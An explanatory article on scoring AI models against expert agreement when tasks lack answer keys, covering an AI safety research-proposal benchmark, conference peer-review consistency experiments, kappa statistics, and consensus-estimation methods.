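# Human agreement as ground truth for tasks that are hard to verify

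## Tasks that have no answer key

Human agreement as ground truth is the practice of scoring an AI model by how often its judgements match those of people, usually experts. It is a fallback for tasks without known correct answers. Researchers normally measure models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items that typically come with an answer key, such as the solution to an equation or the tests a program must pass. Much of the work people would like AI models to do has no such key. Nobody can look up whether an essay is good or whether a research project deserves a year of someone's time, so anyone who builds a benchmark for these tasks needs another source of correct answers.

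Research on AI safety, the study of risks from AI systems and how to reduce them, shows the difficulty well. Suppose a mentor can fund one project, with two junior researchers for four months, and receives two proposals. Both respond to a complaint used as a prompt in *TASTE*, a benchmark of AI safety research proposals (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026): defences against prompt injection (attacks that hide instructions in the text a model reads) score well on benchmarks, but novel attacks get through once the system is in use. One proposal would collect the attacks that got through and measure how they differ from the attacks in the benchmarks. The other would train a model to invent new attacks and run the defences against them. The mentor has to decide which proposal is better.

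The mentor could mean by "better" that the project would produce the larger finding, that other researchers would build on it, or that systems in use five years later would be safer because of it. A project can easily meet one of these criteria and fail another, for example by producing a striking finding that nobody builds on. Until somebody decides which criterion counts, neither answer is correct or incorrect.

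Ground truth is whatever an evaluation treats as the correct answer, and the builders of a benchmark choose it. According to a comparison in *SoundnessBench* (2026), MLE-bench tests machine-learning engineering against results from Kaggle, a data-science competition site, and PaperBench tests the replication of research papers against a human rubric. *TastyBench* ranks papers by how fast they gather citations. An author of *TASTE* remarked in an online discussion that benchmarks of research judgement are simpler to build and scale with crisp metrics than with human preferences.

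A gold label is the recorded answer to a single benchmark item, used to score models. If an experienced researcher prefers the project that invents attacks, and the benchmark's builders record that preference as the answer, then the gold label for the pair is "the second proposal". People who judge items this way are called raters, and an expert rater has professional experience in the field.

### Hard to verify, and fuzzy

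A task is hard to verify when nobody can easily and reliably check its outputs against a known answer or a measured result. Some hard-to-verify tasks still have a clear standard. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of whether a chemical compound can cause cancer. It is clear what a "yes" would mean, but finding out may take years. A fuzzy task is a hard-to-verify task that also lacks clear criteria for a good output. The mentor's choice is fuzzy because two competent people could know all the facts and still disagree about which project is better.

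The word "fuzzy" is used in different ways. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) contrast fuzzy tasks with crisp ones, on which success is verifiable and experts reliably agree. They count spotting a bus in a photograph as fuzzy because it is hard to specify what makes the answer right, even though anyone can see that it is. Bus-spotting gives benchmark builders little trouble, so the narrower sense of "fuzzy", which excludes it, is more useful for evaluation. Bowkis and colleagues use "hard-to-supervise" for fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. This is a stronger claim than saying that outputs are hard to check, because it implies that human labels err in a consistent direction, and collecting more labels does not average out such an error.

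Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) sorts work by how easily people can evaluate it: tasks where the goal is to raise a number, normal science, and conceptual research. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about normal science, because humanity has a good record of evaluating it, and less hopeful about conceptual research. Proposals are hard to classify because the experiments they describe may be normal science, while the argument for running them is often conceptual.

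### Where the truth is when nobody has it

Some tasks have no answer key because the true answer is too expensive to find. A long enough study would answer the cancer question, for example, and a toxicologist's opinion is a cheap substitute for that study. AISI describes a class of tasks on which expertise, cost or time limits human evaluation. When cost is the only obstacle, a human label is an estimate of a result that somebody could obtain, so the builders of a benchmark can check the estimates by paying for the real result on a sample of items.

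Other answers can't be obtained today at any price because they depend on future events, such as whether a research idea will pay off. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues at AISI, observes that an idea for making models more capable is hard to judge in isolation but eventually shows its worth in benchmark scores. The essay *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a more pessimistic view, which it calls common, that even peer review often fails to reveal how much an idea will matter. A label for such an idea is a forecast, which later events may confirm or refute. Evaluators of some safety research can never check their forecasts this way because, as the AISI note points out, nobody can release a misaligned superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability, with aims its makers did not intend), observe the catastrophe and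 then correct the method.

Other tasks have no single correct answer because the criteria for a good output conflict. Suppose everybody agrees on the facts about the mentor's proposals. On a scale from 1 to 5, collecting real attacks rates 5 for importance and 2 for tractability (how feasible it is for a small team), while inventing attacks rates 3 for importance and 5 for tractability. If importance has weight w and tractability has weight 1 − w, collecting scores 5w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 3w, and inventing scores 3w + 5(1 − w) = 5 − 2w. The scores are equal at w = 0.6. A researcher who puts 70% of the weight on importance therefore prefers collecting real attacks, by 4.1 to 3.6, while one who puts 50% on it prefers inventing new ones, by 4.0 to 3.5, and neither is mistaken.

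The numbers in the example are invented, but Baig and colleagues found that their raters did disagree about how to weigh importance, tractability and novelty. A label from either researcher in the example reflects how that researcher weighs these criteria as much as it reflects the quality of the proposal. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) therefore studies disagreement among experts in its own right, rather than treating it only as an error to remove from the data.

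Philosophical questions are difficult to place in this scheme. Cooper and colleagues call a question conceptual when people have no realistic access to its true answer and no widely accepted method for resolving it, but can still make progress by debating arguments. Whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory is one of their examples. The definition leaves open whether a true answer exists. To get around this problem, they have experts rate arguments for and against a position instead of the position itself, expecting that people can agree an objection is strong without agreeing on which side is right.

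Comparing two research proposals can involve all of these difficulties. Whether somebody has already done the work is a fact, but establishing it takes a long search. Whether the technique will generalise is a forecast, and how much novelty should count is a choice about how to weigh the criteria. The gold label combines all three judgements into a single choice between the proposals.

### Scoring by pairs

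Absolute grades are hard to compare because one person may give a 3 to work that another would give a 4. Many evaluators therefore use a pairwise format, in which the model sees two outputs, such as two proposals, and picks the better one. A model that guesses at random will match the label on half the pairs on average, but its score will vary by luck. On a benchmark of 100 independent pairs, it will score between 40% and 60% about 96% of the time.

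Evaluators usually report the result of a pairwise benchmark with human labels as "accuracy", which is the share of pairs on which the model picked the same output as the gold label. An accuracy of 60% means that the model matched the label on six pairs in ten. The model was wrong about the other four only if the labels for those pairs were right.

The format also loses information. A rater who finds two proposals about equally good can't record this unless the builders allow ties, and a tied pair has no preference for a model to match. A pair that the rater found obvious counts as much as one the rater found difficult. Cooper and colleagues keep some of this information in one of their metrics by weighting each mistake by the gap between the human ratings, so a model is penalised much more for preferring a terrible argument to an excellent one than for swapping two that are nearly equal.

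### Agreement, with and without luck

The agreement rate is the share of comparisons on which two raters, or a rater and a gold label, give the same answer. It is easy to compute and easy to misread, because people who answer at random also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

In the formula, p_o is the observed agreement rate, and p_e is the rate expected if each rater kept their overall mix of answers but assigned them at random. The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and negative for agreement below that level.

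Suppose two raters each decide whether to fund or reject the same 100 proposals. The table shows two possible results.

| | Answers evenly split | One answer dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters fund | 40 | 88 |
| Only rater 1 funds | 10 | 5 |
| Only rater 2 funds | 10 | 5 |
| Both raters reject | 40 | 2 |
| Agreement rate (p_o) | 80% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by luck (p_e) | 50% | 87% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.23 |

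With evenly split answers, each rater funds 50 proposals out of 100. By chance alone, they would both fund a proposal 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the time and both reject it another 25%, so p_e is 0.5 and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. When one answer dominates, each rater funds 93 proposals, p_e is 0.93 × 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.87, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87) = 0.23. The raters agree more often in the second case, but there is much less evidence that they are judging the same thing. Nearly all their agreement comes from both funding most proposals. They both rejected only 2 of the 12 proposals that at least one of them rejected, so their agreement is little help in finding weak proposals.

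This problem mostly disappears in the pairwise format. If the builders shuffle which proposal comes first, the two answers are about equally common, so p_e is near 0.5 and kappa is about 2p_o − 1. An agreement rate of 80% then gives a kappa of 0.60, and 60% gives 0.20. Other tasks give similar figures when the answers are roughly evenly split. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026), an automated judge of factual correctness matched the human label on 80.3% of responses, with a kappa of 0.60.

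Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more raters. Krippendorff's alpha also works when some judgements are missing and on graded scales, where a 4 versus a 5 is a smaller disagreement than a 1 versus a 5.

Human judges tend to agree more when they have an answer key. In *TRAPSBench* (2026), three judges had the correct answer and only had to decide whether a model's response matched it or the model had declined to answer. Their Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.84 to 0.99. In *EngTrace* (2025), fifteen engineering experts graded worked solutions from language models. Their agreement was 0.966 on the final answers, which are fairly easy to check, and 0.781 on the individual reasoning steps. Agreement fell even though a step in engineering is usually either sound or not.

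Agreement also depends on how hard the categories are to tell apart, so a high figure may only mean that the raters had easy distinctions to draw. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) hand-checked an automated judge that sorted parts of answers by whether they dealt with the question, and the two matched on 28 of 30 parts (kappa 0.89). The paper then added a category for answers that also slipped in an extra claim. On a fresh sample, the match fell to 18 of 30 (kappa 0.45), and five of the twelve disagreements were the author's own errors.

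### Agreeing and being right

Kappa corrects for chance agreement but not for errors the raters share. If every rater unknowingly prefers the longer of two proposals, they will agree almost perfectly and kappa will be close to 1, even though the labels measure length.

Reliability is how consistent repeated or independent judgements are. Validity is how well a measurement captures the quality it is meant to measure. The agreement rate and kappa both measure reliability, as does comparing a rater's judgements with the same rater's later ones. When the *EngTrace* experts regraded a few responses without seeing their earlier grades, each expert's two sets of grades agreed at a Cohen's kappa of 0.828. Some of the disagreement between experts therefore probably comes from each expert's own inconsistency.

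Low reliability limits validity, but high reliability does little to guarantee it. Suppose two raters answer questions that each have two possible answers, one of them true. Whenever the raters disagree, exactly one is right. If they agree on a fraction a of the questions, their average accuracy is at most (1 + a)/2, reached if they are right every time they agree, and at least (1 − a)/2, reached if they are wrong every time they agree. Raters who agree on 50% of questions can average at most 75% accuracy, and raters who agree on 80% could average anywhere from 10% to 90%.

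Whole fields have been confidently wrong, even though nobody expects experts to fall near the bottom of that range. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium through which light supposedly travelled. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it, so a panel of them would presumably have agreed closely in their labels. Physicists gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

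Baig and colleagues point out that evaluators have no such experiment for the tasks that are hardest to verify, so they can score models only against human judgement. Human judgements often conflict, and it is then unclear whose should count as the answer.

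## Why researchers disagree about research proposals

Researchers often disagree about the quality of research, even when they work in the same field and read the same text. The best measurements of this disagreement come from a machine-learning conference whose organisers twice sent a sample of submitted papers to two separate committees. Those papers included results, while a proposal can only describe what its author hopes to find, so there is little reason to expect closer agreement about proposals.

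### The same papers, two committees

In 2014 the programme chairs of NeurIPS, one of the most prominent machine learning conferences, picked about 10% of the 1,678 submissions at random and divided the reviewers into two committees. Each selected paper went through review twice, once with each committee, with separate author replies and decisions. The chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) that the committees made different decisions on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process.

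The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with 882 papers, without telling the reviewers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports split decisions on 203 of them.

| | NeurIPS 2014 | NeurIPS 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accept | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepts | 43 | 203 |
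| Neither committee accepts | 101 | 580 |
| Agreement rate | 74% | 77% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0.34 |

The two committees agreed on about 75% of papers, but they would often have agreed by chance because each rejected most papers. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about a third in both years when calculated from the counts. Authors would notice the inconsistency most among accepted papers, because each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

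The 2021 agreement rate is also slightly inflated because it counts 118 withdrawn papers as agreements. Their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews, so neither committee reached a decision. Most of these papers had probably received poor reviews from both committees, so counting them is defensible. Without them, the committees disagreed on 203 of 764 papers, or 27%, which is close to the 26% in 2014.

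The committees agreed least about which papers were best. If the 2021 conference had accepted only the papers recommended for a talk or a highlighted slot, one committee would have chosen 29 and the other 25, with only 3 in common. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions, so unanimity within a small panel doesn't guarantee that another panel will agree.

Nobody has run a third experiment of this kind, according to *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026). Huang, an independent researcher, instead used public review scores to estimate how often a second committee would have reversed decisions at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. The estimate for 2017 to 2025 is 20–25%, with no robust trend. When Huang tested the method on NeurIPS 2021, it predicted disagreement on 21.9% of papers, while the real committees had disagreed on 26.6% of those that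 received decisions. The true figure for ICLR may therefore be somewhat higher, and Huang calls the headline numbers exploratory.

Cortes and Lawrence also estimated how much of each score came from the reviewer's own opinion. They modelled the score that reviewer j gives to paper i as a sum of three parts:

score = fᵢ + bⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here fᵢ is the part of the judgement that all reviewers of the paper share, bⱼ is how generous or harsh the reviewer is in general, and εᵢⱼ is the reviewer's particular opinion of this paper. The estimated variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, so general harshness mattered fairly little. After Cortes and Lawrence removed it, about half of the remaining variation came from opinions that other reviewers did not share.

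The shared part, labelled "objective quality" in the model, would also include any mistake that all the reviewers made. Similarly, εᵢⱼ includes both the error of a reviewer who misread a proof and the preference of a reviewer who cares unusually much about novelty. To tell error from preference, somebody has to ask the reviewers for their reasons.

### Funding panels

Reviewers of grant applications seem to agree even less. Studies of grants usually report an intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications rather than from the reviewers or the circumstances of the review. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier results for single reviewers: 0.17 to 0.37 at the US National Science Foundation, 0.26 at the Austrian Science Fund and 0.29 at a Norwegian funder that had already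 tried to raise agreement. The variances from NeurIPS 2014 imply about 0.46 (1.28 out of a total of 2.79), although conferences and funders differ in too many ways for a strict comparison.

Averaging several reviewers helps. If a single reviewer's scores have reliability r, the average of k reviewers has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. With r = 0.26, it takes nine reviewers to reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability. Four reviewers, the number who rated each proposal in *TASTE*, would reach only 0.58.

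*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, however, reports very high agreement among experts who assessed applications to an EU research programme, even before they met to discuss them. The paper suggests that the high quality of the applications may partly explain this. If nearly every application is good, reviewers will give similar scores even if they would rank the applications quite differently. The result is therefore less reassuring for anyone who needs to know which of two good proposals is better.

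A recent German trial shows that how well reviewers seem to agree depends on the measure chosen. The Volkswagen Foundation, a private research funder, ran its usual panel alongside distributed peer review, in which applicants review each other's proposals. The foundation reports a "high level of agreement" because eight of the ten applications recommended by the applicants also reached the panel's final stage. But reaching the final stage is easier than winning, and the research team mentions only "some overlap" in its summary in *Could Distributed Peer Review Better Decide Grant Funding?* (Social Science Space, 2025).

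Stafford, a member of that team, is more pessimistic. He writes in *Distributed Peer Review* that a second run with the same applicants would very probably have picked different winners. He adds that two panels at the Dutch research council NWO, given the same proposals, agreed only slightly more than chance would predict.

Stafford also claims that no number of extra reviews would have produced a stable ranking of the Volkswagen proposals. This is plausible for any number of reviewers a funder could realistically recruit, but it is too strong if taken literally, because the average score from a fixed pool of reviewers eventually settles. He suggests that either the proposals were too close in quality for reviewers to tell apart, or the reviewers applied different standards. He thinks different standards are more likely, but the scores alone are not enough to determine which explanation is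 right.

### The reasons raters gave

Baig and colleagues have more direct evidence, because they recorded pairs of raters discussing their disagreements. Fable 5, a language model made by Anthropic, summarised the disagreements from the transcripts, drew up a list of causes from the summaries, and assigned each of 129 disagreements to one main cause.

| Main cause | Share | What could settle the disagreement |
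|---|---|---|
| Different empirical expectations | 23% | Results that do not exist yet |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% | Possibly nothing, unless the builders fix the weights |
| One rater misread the proposal | 17% | Reading it again |
| One rater did not know relevant earlier work | 9% | Reading the earlier work |
| Both raters found the text confusing | 6% | A clearer text |
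| Unclear how far the proposals answer the prompt | 5% | A ruling from the builders |
| Other reasons | 19% | Varies |

These shares are rough. With only 129 disagreements, the 23% has a margin of about 7 percentage points either way from sampling error alone, so the order of the three largest causes could easily be different in another sample. All the disagreements also come from the same ten researchers. Baig and colleagues say they reviewed all AI-assisted work, but they don't report how often a person would have chosen the same category as the model.

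The transcripts have another limitation, which would remain even if people had done the classifying. They contain the reasons raters gave, but a rater can give a reason for a score that was partly arbitrary. Hesselberg and colleagues describe "occasion noise", the variation in one person's judgements of the same case on different days. A rater who gave a proposal a 3 on Tuesday but would have given it a 4 on Wednesday will still defend the 3 in a discussion, probably by pointing to a real weakness.

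The list also has no category for close calls, which were common at NeurIPS. After the 2021 experiment, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed the senior members of each committee the other committee's reviews of the papers on which the two had split. They received feedback on 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of the responses, the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In 45%, the respondent stood by their own committee's decision, and in only 7% did the respondent think the other committee had been right. The committees had also marked some recommendations as able to move up or down a grade. If those near misses count as agreement, the share of split decisions falls from 23% to 16%.

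When two proposals are about equally good, a benchmark's gold label for the pair is nearly arbitrary, although a mentor who followed it would lose little if it were wrong. Some of the 129 disagreements in *TASTE* were probably over such pairs, and the raters' reasons would make those disagreements look more substantial than they were.

### Errors

Misreading, unfamiliar earlier work and confusing text account for 32% of the disagreements. These are the easiest to deal with because they concern facts that raters could look up. If a rater thinks a project will train a new model when the proposal is only to test existing ones, that rater is wrong. A gold label that depends on this misreading should not be treated as ground truth, even if the rater was confident.

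The remedy depends on the error. A rater who misread a proposal can reread it. When both raters find the proposal confusing, each may be judging a different imagined project, so the builders have to rewrite or drop it. The *TASTE* proposals were compressed from longer drafts to about 280 words, which may have made them harder to follow.

Earlier work changes what a project is worth. *TASTE* instructed its raters to mark down a proposal that added nothing to a widely circulated public paper. A rater who has never seen the paper will overrate the proposal, and a colleague can correct this by naming the paper. Similarly, the NeurIPS committees reached different decisions on some submissions because only one committee had noticed closely related earlier work, an incorrect proof or a flaw in the method.

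Counting disagreements understates how common these errors are. If both raters have missed the same paper, their agreement hides the error. Suppose each of two raters independently has a 30% chance of not knowing a relevant paper. Only one of them will know it 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), and neither will know it 9% of the time. Raters with similar training are likely to have read the same papers, which makes shared ignorance more common than this calculation suggests.

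The instructions said that every proposal answered its prompt well enough and asked raters to judge the ideas themselves. The 5% of disagreements about fit to the prompt therefore suggest that at least one rater in each case was using a criterion that the builders had excluded. The builders decide what the benchmark is about, so they could settle these disagreements by repeating the instruction, whereas new facts would not help.

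### Different expectations

Two raters can read a proposal correctly, know the same literature and still expect different results. According to Baig and colleagues, they may disagree, for example, about how well a technique will generalise or how future AI systems will behave.

Two mentors can want the same thing from research and still choose different projects because they disagree about a probability. In the earlier choice between collecting real prompt-injection attacks and training a model to invent new ones, both might agree that inventing attacks is worth 10 points if the method works on new systems and nothing if it fails, while collecting real attacks is worth a guaranteed 4 points. A mentor who gives the method a 60% chance of working values that project at 6 points and chooses it. A mentor who gives it a 30% chance values it at 3 points and chooses to collect real attacks.

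The gold label for such a pair is a forecast. A benchmark that treats it as the correct answer penalises a model for forecasting differently, even if the model's forecast later turns out to be better.

Running the project would provide evidence, but a single result would not show which mentor had judged better. Events with a 30% chance happen fairly often, so a success would not prove the mentor who gave that figure wrong. Comparing the mentors properly would require many forecasts from each, along with the results.

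Some expectations about a research project cannot be checked against results for a long time. Stafford points out that the benefits may arrive decades later, and that researchers may still dispute the project's value once the work is complete.

### Different weights

In another 21% of the disagreements, the raters valued importance, tractability and novelty differently, or disagreed about how to combine them into an overall preference. As in the earlier example with scores for importance and tractability, this can lead two raters to prefer different proposals even when they agree on every score.

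If researchers differ only in how they weight the criteria, better information will not make them agree, and a larger panel will not produce a single right answer. If 60% of researchers care most about importance and 40% care most about tractability, a majority vote from a large panel will reliably favour the more important project because most members put importance first, not because the other 40% made a mistake.

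The question "Which proposal is better?" may have no answer that every competent person must accept. Builders can get a more definite answer by specifying how to weigh the criteria, for example by asking which proposal is better for a funder who gives importance 70% of the weight. Raters may still disagree about how important each project is. The *TASTE* instructions gave raters more discretion, suggesting that they average a score for the research question and a score for the approach, and lean towards whichever mattered more in that area of research.

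Separate scores for each criterion at least make the weights visible. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, compared ideas from a language model with ideas from specialists in natural language processing. They call reviewing ideas "notoriously subjective" and tried to make it less so by defining separate scales for novelty, excitement, feasibility and expected effectiveness. Their 79 expert reviewers wrote 298 reviews without knowing who had produced each idea. On average, they rated the model's ideas as more novel and slightly less feasible, though the study was too small to confirm the difference in feasibility. If both differences are real, a reader who cares mainly about novelty will favour the model's ideas, while one who needs a project that is sure to work may favour the human ones.

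Clear criteria do not remove all disagreement. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues asked four researchers to rate 32 one-page project plans with a detailed scoring guide. The guide covered clarity, methods, resources and feasibility, but left out novelty because the human and AI authors had all worked from the same set of project ideas. Even without novelty to score, the reviewers often disagreed, so reviewers can evidently differ about whether a plan is sound as well as about the value of novelty.

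In practice, weights and expectations are hard to tell apart. A rater who says that tractability matters most may simply be predicting that ambitious four-month projects will produce nothing. One way to test this is to ask the rater to suppose that both projects will certainly finish. If the preference changes, the disagreement was at least partly about what would happen. The *TASTE* transcripts record ordinary conversations, in which people rarely separate the two, so the division between the 23% and the 21% is probably less precise than it looks.

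### A disagreement that survived discussion

Baig and colleagues reproduce the summary of one disagreement that discussion did not resolve. Two researchers ranked three proposals, A, B and C. Both put B last, but the first preferred A with strong confidence and the second preferred C with weak confidence.

Proposal A would check whether jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its safety rules, leave detectable traces. The first researcher defended it as the simplest project and a necessary first step. The second thought it lacked novelty and did little more than carry out what the prompt had asked for. After discussing it, they still disagreed and kept their rankings.

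The two researchers seem to weigh a sound first step and novelty differently, but the rest of the summary suggests that they may also disagree about facts. The first researcher said that she had not personally seen relevant papers. The second cited research showing that jailbroken models sometimes lie, and thought that this might leave a signal in the probabilities that a model assigns to words. Whether relevant work already exists is a factual question, and an experiment could test whether the signal exists.

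The two researchers therefore differ in their expectations and their weights, and possibly in what they know. Finding out how much each difference contributed would require giving the first researcher the papers to see whether she still preferred A, then telling both researchers whether the signal was real. Any remaining disagreement would reflect their weights. The table allows only one main cause for each disagreement, so its shares describe what stood out in each conversation more than what produced the disagreement.

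The outcome also depends on whether one uses the rankings or the overall scores. The first researcher still ranked A above C, but she now gave both an overall score of 3. *TASTE* derives preferences from the overall scores, so her judgement became a tie, even though the two researchers' rankings still conflicted. A tie may be the most accurate label for such a pair. If the better choice depends on how much novelty should count, the two researchers' judgements don't justify labelling either proposal as better.

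### Would narrower experts agree more?

Different expectations often caused disagreement, so Baig and colleagues recommend that future projects assign proposals according to researchers' narrower areas of expertise. Their raters sometimes judged work outside their specialities. A specialist in jailbreaks, for example, is more likely to know the papers relevant to a jailbreak proposal and to have seen similar techniques fail.

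Evidence from grant review gives little support to the idea that specialists agree more. Hesselberg and colleagues expected them to when they analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders, but reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed slightly more than general panel members. The funders did not assign reviewers at random, so specialists may have received applications that were harder to judge.

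*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* similarly found almost no difference between more and less expert pairs of reviewers in how often they agreed that an application deserved funding. Both kinds of pair agreed on 81–82% of the weaker applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. The more expert pairs' scores were slightly further apart.

Co-authors provide an even stricter test, because nobody knows a paper better than the people who wrote it. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked NeurIPS authors who had submitted several papers together to rank those papers by scientific contribution. Co-authors disagreed about the papers' relative merits about a third of the time, compared with half the time if they had answered at random. They can hardly have misread their own work, and they presumably knew much the same literature. Most of their disagreement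 must therefore have come from different expectations, different weightings of the criteria, or papers that were too close to rank.

The recommendation could still be a good one, because a benchmark needs more than agreement. Specialists may disagree more than outsiders because each notices problems that outsiders miss, while outsiders all rely on the same superficial signs of quality. Narrower expertise should reduce the 9% of disagreements that come from unfamiliarity with earlier work, and it may prevent some misreadings. It could also improve the forecasts behind a label without making them more alike.

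It is much less likely to help with differences in weights. A researcher who knows more about jailbreaks still has to judge how much novelty should count, and specialists have their own reasons to favour particular kinds of work. Stafford argues that a reviewer can be too expert, since the few people who work on a narrow topic are often collaborators or rivals of the applicant. AI safety is a small field, so a panel of specialists in one part of it could easily consist of people who have worked together and share assumptions.

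## When agreement is evidence that a judgement is right

If two researchers separately prefer the same proposal, most people will trust that preference more than they would trust one researcher's alone. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. Both researchers answer the same question, and it has a correct answer.
2. Each researcher is right more often than chance.
3. Their errors are independent, so a mistake by one does not make the same mistake by the other any more likely.

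Under these conditions, the researchers will both be right more often than they are both wrong, so an answer they share is more likely to be right than an answer from only one of them. How much more likely depends on how accurate the researchers are.

### Two raters

Suppose two raters compare pairs of proposals, and each picks the better one with probability p. Both are right with probability p² and both are wrong with probability (1 − p)². With only two options, raters who are both wrong have picked the same proposal, so they agree in either case. Their agreement rate is

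a = p² + (1 − p)²

and the share of agreed answers that are right is

p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

| Accuracy of each rater (p) | Agreement rate | Agreed answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 52% | 69% |
| 70% | 58% | 84% |
| 80% | 68% | 94% |
| 90% | 82% | 99% |

Two raters who are each right 70% of the time agree on only 58% of pairs, slightly more than the 50% expected from coin tosses. But when they agree, they are right 84% of the time. So the labels on agreed pairs can be fairly good even when the agreement rate is low.

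An evaluator with no answer key can observe a but not p. Solving the first formula for p gives

p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

*TASTE* reports agreement rates of 53% and 77%. If the premises held, an increase from 53% to 77% would mean that the share of pairs the raters judged correctly had risen from about 62% to 87%.

Even then, the estimate of accuracy is unreliable when agreement is low. If a 53% agreement rate came from 100 independent pairs, the margin of sampling error would be about plus or minus 10 percentage points. A true rate of 63% would imply an accuracy of 0.75, but no accuracy could produce a true rate of 43%, because two independent, equally accurate raters agree at least 50% of the time on average. With 77% agreement across the same number of pairs, the estimated accuracy would range from about 0.81 to 0.92.

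### More raters, and still no answer key

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, extended the argument to larger groups in a 1785 essay. His jury theorem assumes that jurors choose between two options, that each is right with the same probability above one half, and that their errors are independent. A majority is then more likely to be right than a single juror, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the jury grows. If each juror is right 60% of the time, a majority vote of 11 jurors is right about 75% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 is right about 98% of the time. If each juror is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

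The theorem takes the jurors' accuracy as given and offers no way to find it out. With three raters, however, their agreement rates are enough to estimate how accurate each of them is, even if they differ. For any two independent raters,

2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

Suppose raters A and B agree on 74% of pairs, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%. The left-hand sides are then 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the two that involve A and dividing by the third leaves the square of A's term, 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64. A's term is therefore 0.8, which means A is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% for B and 60% for C.

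Dawid and Skene published a more general method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), using anaesthetists' assessments of patients as their example. Their model gives each rater a separate error rate for each possible true answer and assumes that raters' errors are independent given the true answer. The method starts with provisional answers, such as majority votes, and uses them to estimate each rater's error rates. It then recalculates the probability of each answer, giving more weight to raters with fewer estimated errors, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

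This method can give a different answer from the majority's. If A prefers one proposal while B and C prefer the other, the probability of that split is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.072 if A is right and 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.048 if A is wrong. If either proposal was equally likely to be better before the three judged them, A has a 60% chance of being right.

Anthropologists face a similar problem when they ask villagers which illnesses are contagious without knowing which answers the villagers consider correct. Romney, Weller and Batchelder developed cultural consensus theory for this problem in *Culture as Consensus* (1986). The theory assumes that all informants share one answer key, that they answer independently given that key, and that each informant has the same level of knowledge on every question. In the version for yes-or-no questions, an informant knows an answer with probability D and otherwise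 guesses. Since D equals 2p − 1, the theory leads to the same equation as above, and it recovers each informant's D and the most probable answer key.

The answer key that cultural consensus theory recovers contains the answers that members of a culture treat as correct. If villagers all agree that an illness is contagious when it is not, the theory will recover their shared belief. Applied to researchers judging proposals, it would recover the field's conventions about good research, which may or may not pick out the projects that turn out to matter. The Dawid–Skene model has the same limitation, although people who use it often call the recovered answers the truth.

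### Are the raters answering the same question?

Every method so far assumes a single set of correct answers, and the two-rater formula doesn't reveal when there isn't one. Suppose 62% of researchers always prefer the more important project and 38% always prefer the more tractable one. When the two criteria favour different projects, two randomly chosen researchers agree only if they use the same criterion, which has probability 0.62² + 0.38² ≈ 53%.

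This is the two-rater formula again, with p replaced by the larger camp's share of the field. An agreement rate of 53% is equally consistent with everyone answering the same question and getting it right 62% of the time, and with a field split 62% to 38% between two camps in which nobody has made a mistake.

Looking at which raters agree with each other can separate these cases. In a divided field, members of the same camp agree far more often than members of different camps. Cultural consensus theory includes a similar check. If there is one shared answer key, a single factor should account for most of the pattern of agreement (a common rule of thumb requires it to be at least three times as large as the next), and no informant's estimated knowledge should be negative. Two camps that often conflict would fail at least one of these conditions.

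The check needs many raters to judge the same items, which is expensive when the raters are experts. It is still worth doing for research proposals, because raters may weigh the criteria differently, as some did in *TASTE*.

### Are they better than chance?

Agreement cannot establish that raters are better than chance. The formula for a gives the same result for p and 1 − p, so raters who are right 30% of the time agree on 58% of pairs, just like raters who are right 70% of the time. But when the less accurate raters agree, they are right only 16% of the time. Solving the formula for p gives 0.70 rather than 0.30 only because we assume that raters are better than chance and so take the positive square root.

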